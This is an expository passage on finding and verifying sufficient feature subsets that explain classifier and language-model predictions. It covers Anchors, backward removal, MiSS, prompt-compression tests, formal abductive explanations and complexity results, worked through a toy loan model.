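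They draw the free features from the circuit, conditional on the kept ones, to measure the probability that the decision stays the same (the *same-decision probability*) and the average score (the *expected prediction*). Computing the same-decision probability exactly is NP-hard even when both the classifier and the distribution are naive Bayes models. The expected prediction is much easier to compute for some pairs of models, including decision trees with probabilistic circuits, so Wang and colleagues use it to search and then estimate the same-decision probability by sampling. Drawing 10,000 completions of a handwritten digit from their circuit took about a second.

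The choice of distribution matters more for some data than for others. Anchors fell far short of its target on the handwritten digits, but on the census table it averaged 0.98 with about two features. Wang and colleagues' own sets, which were of similar size, averaged 0.97. Ordinary perturbation may therefore be adequate for a short table, although two datasets are limited evidence.

Filling in text realistically can also cause problems. Hase and colleagues tested a rule that averages predictions over words proposed by a language model, and it regularly did more than 10 points worse than the best rule. One possible reason is that a fluent completion of a mostly missing review can easily turn praise into criticism, so a drop in accuracy need not mean that the input was unlike the classifier's training data. Still, the result shows that plausible replacements alone don't keep a prediction stable.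 For images, *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses a less computationally demanding method, filling the masked regions with noise computed separately for each picture to stay as close to the training data as possible.

### Training the model on masked inputs

The other reply is to train the model on masked inputs, so that they are no longer unlike its training data. Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every example to each training batch, keeping the label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs and nearly eliminated the differences between replacement rules.

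Training on masked inputs also changed which sets looked sufficient. On the sentence-pair task, the best sets found by random search left an ordinary model 1.5 points more confident than the full input did, while the best sets for models trained on masked inputs left them 15.4 points less confident. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make it easier to find a few words that push confidence to an extreme, so part of the apparent sufficiency came from the masking. Their other datasets showed no large change of this kind.

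Jain and colleagues found that training with half the patches removed makes ResNets much steadier too. Vision transformers, which process an image as a collection of patches, hardly need this training. One can leave patches out, and the network usually keeps its prediction or moves to a related class. Where the architecture allows it, leaving patches out is the easiest remedy for images.

Someone who can only query a model through its supplier can't retrain it, so Sridhar and colleagues correct its output instead. They multiply the model's class scores by a matrix and add a constant, both fitted so that masked inputs receive the class the model gave to the full input. Using separate corrections for different fractions of masked input works better than using a single one.

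The drawback of both remedies is that the explanation then describes the retrained or corrected model. A bank can avoid this by training on masked applications before it deploys a model. But to explain a refusal it issued last month, it must test the model that made that decision, so conditional draws are the better choice.

### What to report

Someone else can reproduce a sufficient set only if the report specifies the exact model (including any retraining or correction), the instance, the units that count as features, the required closeness and the replacement rule. The report must define the rule as well as name it, because a name can be ambiguous. Poolpol and colleagues used "black" to mean −10 on a normalised scale, which was darker than anything in their test images, and got different results when they filled the omitted inputs with each image's minimum value instead.

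For a fixed value, the report should give the number and say whether it applies before or after normalisation. If the value is an average, the report should also name the dataset it was computed from. For random draws, it should give the distribution, whether the draws are independent or conditional, the number of samples, the random seed and, if the draws are conditional, the fitted model of the data. For the strict rules, it should list the permitted values of each feature, or give the radius and how distance is measured. If several sets tie, as B's do, it should also give the search order that picked one.

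A complete entry for A could read: "With steady income held at 'yes', the probability of approval is 0.90, compared with 0.45 when nothing is held. The other features are drawn independently, with defaults and second loans at 10% each and cars and savings at 50% each. Half of applicants have a steady income. The probabilities are calculated exactly over all combinations."

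## Searching for a small set by querying the model

The loan model has only 32 sets of features, so we can check them all. A model with 40 features has about 1.1 trillion, so we can test only a tiny fraction and have to choose it well. Several methods do this by running the model on altered inputs and comparing the outputs. They need no access to the model's internals, so they also work on a model available only through an online interface. Some start with the whole input and remove features, while others start with nothing and add them.

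### Removing features one at a time

Carter and colleagues look for a collection of sufficient sets that have no features in common. The collection should meet three criteria, where a set's "score" is the model's score with every feature outside the set at its average value:

1. Each set's score reaches the cut-off τ.
2. No smaller set inside any of them reaches τ.
3. The features left over, taken together, do not reach τ.

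Checking every candidate against these criteria would take far too long, so they use a procedure that meets them approximately:

1. Start with the full input. Try masking each feature in turn, then permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until every feature is masked, keeping a record of the order.
2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the features in reverse order, beginning with the one removed last, until the score reaches τ. The restored features form a sufficient set.
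3. Mask that set permanently and repeat the first two steps on the remaining features. Stop when those features together score below τ.

For applicant A, we use the same population averages as before and a cut-off of 5 points.

| Fact about A masked next | Score of what remains |
|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 6.0 |
| second open loan | 6.9 |
| no car | 7.4 |
| no recent default | 7.1 |
| savings | 6.1 |
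| steady income | 3.6 |

We mask the two facts that count against A first, because masking them raises the score. Carter and colleagues found the same pattern in text, where the first words masked were generally evidence against the decision. When we rebuild from a score of 3.6, restoring the income alone brings it to 6.1, so {a} is the first set. The other four facts together give a score of only 3.5, so the search ends.

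Carter and colleagues prove that masking any one feature of a set brings its score below τ, and that masking all the sets together brings the full input's score below τ. The first guarantee follows from the order in which the procedure removes features. When it removed one more feature from the chosen set, it took the one whose loss lowered the score least, and the score still fell below τ. Removing any other feature would have lowered the score at least as much.

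These guarantees don't ensure that the sets are subset-minimal, because it may still be possible to remove several features at once, as with delta-sufficient sets. The procedure can also miss a set, because the leftover features include facts that count against the decision. If A's cut-off were 4.9, the clean record and the savings alone would reach it (3.6 + 0.3 + 1). The search would still stop after {a}, because the second loan and the missing car lower the score of the four leftover facts to 3.5.

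The first backward pass over p features takes p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 runs of the model. That is 15 runs for the loan model, about 5,000 for a 101-position stretch of DNA, and about 308,000 for a 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digit. Finding k sets takes on the order of p²k runs. Running all the candidates of a round in parallel reduces the waiting time to the order of pk, but the total computation stays the same.

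Stopping the backward pass as soon as the score drops below τ would save some of this work. Carter and colleagues run the full pass because a neural network's score can fall below the cut-off and then recover as the pass removes more features. They show this for a handwritten 9 with a cut-off of 0.7. Stopping at the first drop would have given a set that scored 0.700, while the full pass found a smaller one that scored 0.704.

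### Tests on reviews, DNA and digits

The first test used a recurrent neural network that predicts aroma ratings from beer reviews, with cut-offs of 0.85 for strongly positive ratings and 0.45 for strongly negative ones. Carter and colleagues compared backward removal with three other ways of ordering the words. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the review. The third method masks each word once and records how far the prediction falls. The researchers then applied the same rebuilding step to every ordering, so all the resulting sets reached the cut-off but could differ in length.

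| How the words were ordered | Median set, % of review | Longest set, % of review |
|---|---|---|
| Backward removal | 3.9 | 17.3 |
| Masking each word once | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| LIME | 7.2 | 84.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7 | 89.7 |

Masking each word once takes only one run per word, but the median set it finds is about 30% longer than the median set from backward removal. For a long document, needing fewer runs may justify the longer set. When Carter and colleagues limited the other methods to the number of words that backward removal had kept, the model's predictions from those words often fell far short of the cut-off.

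In some of the reviews, a human annotator had marked the sentences about aroma. These sentences were often insufficient for the network. In one case, its prediction fell from 0.928 to about 0.62 when it received only those sentences.

Carter and colleagues used 422 DNA datasets, each recording where a particular protein binds, and trained a separate convolutional network on each. They searched for sufficient sets in the sequences with the top 10% of predicted scores and usually found one set per sequence. They compared these sets with known binding patterns from JASPAR, a public database. The sets from backward removal were closer to the known patterns than those from every other method they tried, with p-values of at most 0.00001. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of lengths, because the database doesn't depend on the networks.

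For the MNIST digits, Carter and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7 and compared a convolutional network with 99.1% accuracy to a simpler network with 98.3%. A set of pixels that was sufficient for one network was typically insufficient for the other. The convolutional network relied mainly on compact strokes that made up a small part of the digit, and the simpler one on pixels spread across it. The researchers conclude that the convolutional network would more easily mistake another handwritten character for a 4 if the two characters shared a few strokes.

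Two text models that predicted aroma almost equally well also differed in their sufficient sets. Many of the convolutional model's sets were general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", which could just as well refer to taste. The recurrent model's sets were more often combinations such as "complex aroma".

### Building a rule from nothing

Anchors works in the opposite direction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, present each explanation as an if-then rule. For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model predicts a positive review. Two numbers describe a rule A:

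precision(A) = Pr[f(z) = f(x)], for a random input z that satisfies A

coverage(A) = Pr[a random input satisfies A]

Precision is the probability that a delta-sufficient set has to keep at or above δ. Coverage measures how many other inputs the rule applies to. Since the precision has to be estimated from samples, Ribeiro and colleagues allow a small probability γ of being wrong about it. They look for the rule with the highest coverage that satisfies

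Pr[precision(A) ≥ δ] ≥ 1 − γ.

The basic search begins with an empty rule, which applies to every input. It tries adding each true fact about the instance, keeps the one with the highest estimated precision, and repeats until the rule meets the target. For applicant B, with δ = 0.95 and independent draws from the same population as before, the two rounds look like this:

| Fact about B | Precision alone | Precision with the recent default |
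|---|---|---|
| steady income | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| no car | 0.57 | 1 |
| recent default | 0.89 | |
| no savings | 0.57 | 1 |
| second open loan | 0.66 | 1 |

In the first round, the default has the highest precision, but it is below 0.95. In the second round, adding no car, no savings or a second loan to the default raises precision to 1. Coverage can rule out the second loan, because a default with a second loan applies to only 1% of applicants, but it leaves the other two tied because a default combined with no car or with no savings applies to 5%.

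Ribeiro and colleagues reason that short rules are likely to cover more inputs, so the basic search looks for a short rule without computing coverage. This usually works, but in the loan model the three-fact rule "no car, no savings and a second loan" applies to 2.5% of applicants, more than the two-fact rule about the default and the second loan. A fuller version of the search extends several partial rules at once and skips candidates with low coverage.

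### How many samples each rule needs

Drawing the same number of samples for every candidate would waste runs on obviously poor rules. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine, and playing it means drawing an input that satisfies the rule and checking whether the model's decision stays the same.

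The search uses an existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval around each rule's estimated precision. At every step it samples two rules: the one with the highest estimate and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper limit. Sampling stops once the first rule's lower limit is above the second's upper limit, or within a tolerance ε of it. The chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's, with probability at least 1 − γ.

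In B's first round, the default scores 0.89 and the second loan 0.66, so the intervals separate quickly. In the second round, the three best candidates are exactly equal, so sampling could continue indefinitely without the tolerance.

The best candidate rule may still not be good enough, so the search keeps sampling it until its lower limit is above δ or its upper limit is below δ. The search ends if the rule passes and otherwise adds another fact to it.

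The intervals are based on the KL divergence, a measure of difference between probabilities, which makes them narrow when a precision is close to 1. If every draw keeps the decision, 59 draws are enough to rule out a precision below 0.95 with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A one-sided Hoeffding bound would need about 600. Actual searches need more than 59 draws because they compare many rules and check the interval limits repeatedly.

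### What the rules revealed, and when they fail

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method with a target of 0.95 to models for tables, text and images. For a model that predicts whether a loan will go bad, a credit score of 649 or lower was enough for "bad loan". The rule for a good loan required both a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. For a model of reoffending, one rule predicted re-arrest for people who were male, black and unmarried, with one to five prior offences and a crime that wasn't against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using this model for bail decisions would be unfair.

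One of the shortest rules showed that a model was hardly using the question. A system that answers questions about pictures replied "dog" when asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the word "What" alone was a sufficient rule for that answer. The system also answered "dog" when asked "What floor is featured in this picture?" about the same picture.

The running time depends on how easily a short rule reaches the target. *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) tested Anchors on ten tabular datasets with a logistic-regression model. Anchors took less than 0.2 seconds per explanation on nine of them. It took 2.2 seconds on the tenth, which had 64 features, but only 0.04 seconds on another with 60. The average precision was 75% on the slow dataset and 85% on the fast one, so on the slow dataset the search may have kept extending rules that still fell short of the target. On three-dimensional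 objects, the average time ranged from 6 to 53 seconds.

The Alan Turing Institute also notes that numerical features have to be divided into ranges, which loses detail and can create arbitrary thresholds, and that there may be no suitable rule if the target is strict or the model is very complex. The guarantee covers only the inputs that the method itself generates, which may be why the rules for handwritten digits fell so far short of their target in Wang and colleagues' test.

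Carter and colleagues prefer backward removal because adding features one by one can miss combinations. In "This movie is not bad", "not" and "bad" may each suggest a negative review when alone. A search that adds words would then start with a neutral word such as "movie", which may remain in the final rule despite contributing nothing. A search that removes words starts with the whole phrase, so it can detect that removing either "not" or "bad" breaks the positive prediction.

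### Recovering a language model's next word

A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To explain one prediction, we can treat the preceding text as the input and each token in it as a feature. Vafa et al. (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, look for the smallest set of these tokens from which the model would still predict the same next token.

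*Greedy rationalization* builds this set by adding tokens one at a time until the model makes its original prediction again. Suppose a model reads "The keys to the old wooden cabinet" and predicts "are". Given only "cabinet", it might predict "is". Adding "keys" could restore "are", and the search would then stop.

Finding a ten-token set in a 1,000-token context by adding one token at a time takes at most 1,000 + 999 + … + 991 = 9,955 runs. Removing one token at a time until none remain would take 500,500. Adding tokens takes far less computation when the sufficient set is small, but it has the same problem with combinations as Anchors.

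Most language models learn from complete passages rather than fragments, so Vafa and Blei briefly train the model further to make its predictions from different parts of a context compatible with one another. The explanation then describes the retrained model. Of the methods they compared on language modelling and machine translation, theirs came closest to finding the smallest sets and gave the most faithful rationales. Its rationales were also the most similar to those people had marked in a new dataset.

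### Closeness when the output is a sentence

When a model outputs a class, the class either stays the same or changes. Sentences are harder to compare because their wording can change without changing the meaning, and one changed number can make a sentence wrong even if nearly all its words stay the same. We therefore have to choose which properties of the output the kept parts of a prompt should preserve.

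The strictest choice is to require the model to reproduce the exact text. The text must then be generated in a fixed way, because most chatbots choose words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently each time. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the model always chooses the most probable token.

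Another choice is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T and a reduced prompt S,

Pr(answer | S) = Pr(y₁ | S) × Pr(y₂ | S, y₁) × … × Pr(y_T | S, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Small drops in each token's probability compound over a sentence. If the full prompt gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.99, the sentence has a probability of 0.82. If a reduced prompt lowers each to 0.95, the probability of the sentence falls to 0.36. The model would still produce the same text at zero temperature, so the reduced prompt passes a test of exact wording but loses more than half the probability. A phrase such as "95% sufficient" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the threshold applies to each token or to the whole answer.

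Researchers can allow different wording by measuring similarity, but whether a shortened prompt looks sufficient then depends on the measure. Raiyan and colleagues cut summarisation prompts to half their tokens and scored the resulting summaries from the language model Llama-3 8B against reference texts. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, fell by about a third, from 0.020 to 0.013. BERTScore, which compares words by their representations in another language model, fell only from 0.872 to 0.868, which makes the shorter prompts look almost sufficient.

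Each token in the product above depends on the answer so far as well as on the prompt, which makes later parts of an answer harder to test. If a model copies a name from the prompt into its first sentence and repeats it in the second, it may no longer need the prompt to produce the name. Someone who tests the second sentence with the first left in place could therefore conclude that the prompt hardly matters. To test whether part of a prompt is sufficient for the whole answer, we have to let the model generate the whole answer again.

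### Finding the important parts of a long prompt

*Context attribution* identifies which parts of a prompt led to a chosen part of the answer. Many methods add up the prompt's direct influence on each generated token. Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that this gives misleading explanations when a model reasons in several steps.

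They build a graph in which every generated token or sentence receives weights from everything before it. Suppose a prompt has two sentences, p and q. The first generated sentence gets a weight of 0.8 from p and 0.2 from q. The second gets 0.1 from p, 0.3 from q and 0.6 from the first generated sentence. Counting only direct influence on the second sentence, q comes first. If we also follow the influence through the first generated sentence, the totals are

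p: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

q: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42,

so p comes first. Across several models and datasets, this correction improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average. It ignores negative influence and assumes that influence passes linearly from step to step, so it simplifies what the model computes.

A ranking like this doesn't establish that p is sufficient, or even that p and q together are. The same is true of the ranking in *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which gives each context token a Shapley value for its contribution to a chosen token of the answer. To make the calculation feasible, *TokenShapley* measures contributions with a nearest-neighbour classifier built from the context. The scores therefore measure how well subsets of the context work for that classifier, not whether the language model would give the same answer from the top-ranked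 tokens.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, come closer to a test of sufficiency. They train a second model to give a low "energy" to prompts and answers that fit together and a high one to pairs that don't. They then train another network to choose prompt sentences by minimising

energy(kept sentences, answer) − energy(omitted sentences, answer) + λ × (amount kept).

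The kept sentences should fit the chosen part of the answer, and the omitted ones should not. After training, the network can explain new answers without querying the language model, which is useful when each query costs money. However, the second model measures the fit, so an error in that model can make an insufficient set look sufficient. Rezaee and colleagues can reduce this risk by occasionally running the language model on the selected sentences during training and updating the second model with the results.

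### Running the language model on what is left

Raiyan and colleagues test the kept text on the language model itself. They wanted shorter, cheaper prompts rather than explanations, but their experiment also measures how much of a prompt is enough. A small model, BERT, scores the tokens, and the language model receives only the highest-scoring 80%, 60% or 50% in their original order. These are the results for Llama-3 8B with one of the scoring methods:

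| Task | Full prompt | 80% kept | 60% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.921 |
| Question answering | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.754 | 0.716 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.786 | 0.500 | 0.243 | 0.146 |

Half the tokens were nearly enough for classification, but in mathematics, removing a fifth of the tokens eliminated over a third of the correct answers. Part of this loss came from keeping the wrong tokens, since another compression method also kept 80% and scored 0.740 in mathematics. The larger Llama-3 70B showed the same contrast between tasks. Both models are far behind today's strongest models, so the exact percentages may not apply to those.

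Raiyan and colleagues offer an explanation in the form of a bound. If we delete q tokens,

increase in error ≤ C × (sum of their importance scores) + κ × q(q − 1)/2,

where C and κ are constants for the task. The first term is small when the deleted tokens have low scores. The second allows for pairs of tokens that do more harm when both are missing than the separate losses would suggest. There are 190 such pairs among 20 deleted tokens and 1,225 among 50, so the allowance grows quickly. A ranking of single tokens cannot control this term, which helps explain why the top-ranked parts of a mathematical problem may not be sufficient together.

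These scores measure how often the answers are correct, but a sufficient set of inputs must reproduce the model's original answer, whether right or wrong. With accuracies of 0.949 and 0.942, anywhere from 0.7% to 10.9% of the classifications could have changed, depending on how much the two sets of mistakes overlap. Raiyan and colleagues also suspect that some test material appeared in the models' training data. If so, a few words might be enough to trigger a memorized answer. Comparing each answer with the one from the full prompt would test sufficiency better and would need no new runs.

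### Certifying that no smaller set exists

These searches cannot guarantee a minimum set for models in general, because each follows only one or a few paths through the possibilities. Xing and Lagniez aim for that guarantee while still only querying the model. Their method, MiSS, explains classifiers of *point clouds*, which represent objects such as chairs or cars as thousands of points in space. A list of single points would tell a reader little, so they first group the points into 16 or 40 segments and treat each segment as a feature.

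MiSS tests a set of segments by replacing the other segments with patches from training objects and checking whether the classifier returns the same class at least 85% of the time. It samples in batches of 100 until a confidence limit shows whether the set meets that threshold. If 500 samples aren't enough to show this, MiSS compares the observed percentage with the threshold.

The number of possible sets is still large. With 40 segments and a limit of five per explanation, there are 760,098. MiSS therefore uses a *MaxSAT solver*, a program that finds solutions to a list of yes-or-no constraints while satisfying as many weighted preferences as possible. The search goes through these steps:

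1. Test every segment alone, and use the results to estimate how promising each one is.
2. Ask the solver for a set that meets the current limits on size and favours few, promising segments.
3. Test the proposed set on the classifier.
4. If it passes, record it and look only for smaller sets. If it fails, rule out that set and every set inside it.
5. Update the estimates and ask for another proposal, until none remains or time runs out.

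The search may skip small sizes that look unpromising, but it returns to them later. If the solver determines that no smaller candidate is left, the smallest set found is a minimum one.

Ruling out the sets inside a failed set saves a lot of work, since rejecting one set of five segments also eliminates the 30 smaller non-empty sets it contains. This step assumes that adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, which Xing and Lagniez call the Monotonic Sufficiency Assumption. The assumption always holds under the strict definition, but MiSS judges sufficiency by a probability, which adding a feature can lower.

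Applicant A's case shows how the certificate can then be wrong. With a target of 0.95 and independent draws from the same population as before, the smallest sufficient set is the steady income and the clean record, which give a 0.975 probability of approval. If we also hold A's second loan fixed, the probability drops to 0.75. A search that tests these three facts first would reject them and, with them, the sufficient pair they contain. It could then find that {a, c, d} gives a probability of 1, reject the remaining pairs, and certify that the minimum is three facts when it is two.

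Xing and Lagniez acknowledge that when the assumption fails, checking single removals shows only that no feature can be removed on its own. A sampling error can have a similar effect, because wrongly rejecting one set rules out a whole family of sets. If the search runs out of time, the best set it has found still passes the sufficiency test, but a smaller one may exist.

They compared MiSS with Anchors on two collections of objects, ModelNet40 and ShapeNet, using two classifiers for each.

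| Objects and classifier | Precision, Anchors / MiSS | Coverage, Anchors / MiSS | Seconds, Anchors / MiSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointMLP | 58.6% / 87.0% | 35.2% / 14.9% | 53 / 39 |
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 83.3% / 90.2% | 36.8% / 32.1% | 6 / 20 |
| ShapeNet, PointMLP | 93.8% / 95.0% | 50.1% / 45.2% | 20 / 36 |
| ShapeNet, PointNet | 95.8% / 97.2% | 48.9% / 46.3% | 8 / 21 |

MiSS had higher precision in all four comparisons, but the advantage was large only in the first. Of the ten tabular datasets, MiSS was more precise than Anchors on seven, but less precise on seven than CORELS, an older method that learns lists of rules. Much of MiSS's running time goes into looking for smaller sets after it has found a sufficient one. On ShapeNet with PointMLP, it found the first sufficient set in 4 seconds and completed the search in 36, with almost no difference in precision or coverage.

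Coverage here is the proportion of random selections of segments that include the whole explanation. In their settings, each segment has a 50% chance of being selected, so a one-segment explanation has coverage of about 50% and a two-segment explanation about 25%. The ShapeNet figures therefore suggest that most of those explanations consist of a single segment out of 40. However, the classifier might return the same class fairly often even with no segment held, which would make such short explanations less impressive. MiSS treats the empty set as insufficient without testing it, so there is no baseline to compare the precision figures with. Xing and Lagniez also don't report how often the search finished with a certificate within its 60-second limit.

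### Choosing a search

| Method | Runs of the model | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | about p²/2 per set | no single feature can go; masking all the sets changes the decision | long inputs; average values that form unrealistic inputs |
| Anchors | repeated samples for each candidate fact | precision above the target, with a stated confidence | facts that matter only in combination; targets that no short rule reaches |
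| Greedy rationalization | about nk for k tokens out of n | the same next token | tokens that matter only in combination; answers longer than one token |
| MiSS | up to 500 per candidate set | minimum size, if the search finishes and the assumption holds | facts that count against the decision; running out of time |

For a loan application with 40 entries, a backward pass takes only 820 runs, so there is little reason to use a less thorough search. For a photograph or a long prompt, grouping the input into patches or sentences saves more runs than any change of algorithm. The number of runs in a backward pass grows with the square of the number of features, so halving the features cuts the runs to about a quarter.

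One method can find a set and another can test it, and MiSS already separates these steps. A bank could find a short set through backward removal, then measure its precision on realistic applications. The measured precision would be valid however the bank had found the set, provided that the measurement used fresh samples.

Sampling cannot give certainty unless it covers every case. To be sure that three of 40 yes-or-no facts settle a decision, someone who can only query the model has to try every combination of the other 37, which is about 137 billion runs.

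## Proving that a set suffices

A program that can read the model's weights doesn't have to try all 137 billion combinations. For the loan model, we gave the free features their most favourable values and computed one total, which showed that {c, d} guarantees applicant B's refusal without running all eight completions. A *verifier* extends this reasoning to larger models. It either proves that every permitted input gives the same decision or returns a *counterexample*, a permitted input that changes it.

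A subset-minimal set with such a proof is an *abductive explanation*. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to facts that would account for it. Here the observation is the decision, and the facts must be true of the instance. Shih, Choi and Darwiche found these sets by translating a whole Bayesian network classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that covers every possible input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva instead use a logical solver to check each set separately. They write the model as a list of constraints, then add the facts to hold fixed and the requirement that the decision be different. If the solver proves that no input satisfies all the constraints, the fixed facts are sufficient.

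To test B's missing car and recent default, the list is

b = 0, c = 1, 5a + b − 3c + 2d − e ≥ 5, with a, d and e each 0 or 1.

The total can't exceed 4, so there is no solution and {b, c} guarantees the refusal. If we drop b = 0 from the list, an applicant with a steady income, a car, savings, a default and no second loan reaches 5 points, so the default alone doesn't guarantee the refusal.

We can write a neural network made of ReLU units in the same way. Each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so once we know which units are on, the rest is linear arithmetic. But 160 units have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of on and off. Verifiers avoid checking most of these by passing ranges through the network. For example, if two quantities each lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1. If the final range falls entirely on one side of the cut-off, the proof is complete.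 But the ranges can be too wide. Subtracting one of these quantities from itself always gives 0, but this method still gives a range from −1 to 1. If the final range includes the cut-off, the verifier has to split the problem into cases, and it may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is the *deletion algorithm*, which Bassan and colleagues set out in their paper on neural additive models:

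1. Hold every feature at its value in the instance.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier for a counterexample.
3. If none exists, leave the feature free. Otherwise, hold it again.
4. Go on to the next feature until each has had one turn.

For B, a counterexample exists whenever the highest possible total is 5 or more. If we take the features in alphabetical order, the algorithm runs like this:

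| Fact about B freed next | Highest total then possible | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| steady income | 1 | stays free |
| no car | 2 | stays free |
| recent default | 5 | held again |
| no savings | 4 | stays free |
| second open loan | 5 | held again |

The explanation is {c, e}, the default and the second loan. If we free the default first, we arrive again at the larger set {b, d, e}:

| Fact about B freed next | Highest total then possible | Outcome |
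|---|---|---|
| recent default | 4 | stays free |
| steady income | 4 | stays free |
| no car | 5 | held again |
| no savings | 6 | held again |
| second open loan | 5 | held again |

This set doesn't include the default. Both explanations are correct and neither contains an unnecessary fact, but B would interpret them very differently. A common refinement is to start by freeing the features to which the model is least sensitive, in the hope of getting a smaller set.

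Each feature needs to be tested only once, because counterexamples remain valid. We hold a feature again when some input matches all the other held features but gets a different decision. Later steps only free more features, so the same input still matches the others that remain held. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the safe choice is to hold it. The final set is then still sufficient, but it may contain a feature that could have been freed.

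The argument fails for delta-sufficient sets, where freeing one feature can make another unnecessary. Suppose we want a set for applicant A with δ = 7/8, and each free feature is yes or no with equal probability. If we free the savings first, the probability of approval falls to 1/2, because the missing car and the second loan are still held and count against A, so we hold the savings again. We can then free the car and the second loan while keeping the probability at 7/8 or above. The pass ends with {a, c, d}, although {a, c} reaches 7/8 without the savings. A second pass would fix this case, but for other models even repeated passes may not reach a subset-minimal set.

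### Using counterexamples to find a minimum set

The deletion algorithm uses a counterexample only to decide whether to keep one feature, but counterexamples can also help find a minimum set. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a *contrastive reason* if changing those features alone can change the decision. We will call this a flipping set.

Every sufficient set must share at least one feature with every flipping set. If it missed one, all the features in that flipping set would be free, and changing them would change the decision. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every flipping set is sufficient. If it were not, some counterexample would change only features outside it, and those features would form a flipping set that it misses. A set that shares a member with every set on a list is called a *hitting set*, so the smallest sufficient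 set is the smallest hitting set of the flipping sets.

Applicant A has three minimal flipping sets, {a}, {c} and {d}, because losing any one of those facts means a refusal. A set that shares a fact with each of them must therefore contain a, c and d. B's minimal flipping sets happen to be the same four sets as B's minimal sufficient sets.

We don't need to know every flipping set in advance. We can start with an empty list, find the smallest set that hits everything on it, and ask the verifier whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, we take the counterexample, restore the instance's own values wherever this leaves the decision changed, and add the remaining changed features to the list. For B, the search might go like this:

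| Flipping sets found so far | Smallest set that hits them all | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|
| none | empty | counterexample, which gives {c, d} |
| {c, d} | {c} | counterexample, which gives {b, d, e} |
| {c, d}, {b, d, e} | {d} | counterexample, which gives {c, e} |
| {c, d}, {b, d, e}, {c, e} | {c, d} | sufficient |

The search can stop here because two features are provably the minimum. Any sufficient set must include at least one feature from each of the three flipping sets on the list, and no single feature is in all three. The list is also useful in itself, because each entry is a combination of changes that could get B the loan. However, the list may grow exponentially before the search ends.

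### How hard the problem is

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is *polynomial* if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, which usually means that computers can handle it. The harder classes here correspond to different questions about explanations:

- **NP:** "Can three changes get B the loan?" One successful application proves a yes, and running the model on it takes little time.
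- **coNP:** "Is this set sufficient?" One counterexample proves a no, but a yes may have no short proof.
- **Σ₂ᵖ:** "Does a sufficient set of three features exist?" Someone who guesses the right set still has to show that no completion breaks it.
- **#P:** "How many completions keep the decision?" This requires counting, which can be hard even when finding one example is easy.
- **NPᴾᴾ:** "Does a set of three features exist for which enough completions keep the decision?" This combines a search for a set with a count.

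A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. The table combines results reported or proved by Subercaseaux and colleagues, by Bassan and colleagues, and by Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) in *Additive Models Explained*. The results in the linear row assume yes-or-no features, and those in the delta-sufficient column assume uniform draws.

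| Model | Check that one set is certain | Find the smallest certain set | Find the smallest delta-sufficient set | Find the smallest flipping set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial | polynomial | not polynomial unless #P counting is (FP = #P) | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-hard | not polynomial unless P = NP | polynomial |
| Tree ensemble | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NPᴾᴾ-hard | NP-complete |
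| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NPᴾᴾ-hard | NP-complete |

Finding the shortest reason for a decision tree's decision is NP-hard, even though people often choose trees because they are easy to read. The shortest change is easy to find by counting how many answers must change to reach each leaf that gives the other decision. A subset-minimal certain set is also easy to find for a tree, because deletion needs only one quick check per feature. For neural networks and tree ensembles, finding the shortest reason and finding the shortest change are both hard, but the shortest reason is believed to be harder.

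Even finding a set close to the smallest can take too long. Subercaseaux and colleagues report that Wäldchen and colleagues proved this for delta-sufficient sets of general classifiers, including neural networks. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the minimum size, where d is the number of features and α is any number above 0. With d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500. Returning the whole input already comes within a factor of d, so an efficient algorithm can guarantee little better in the worst case.

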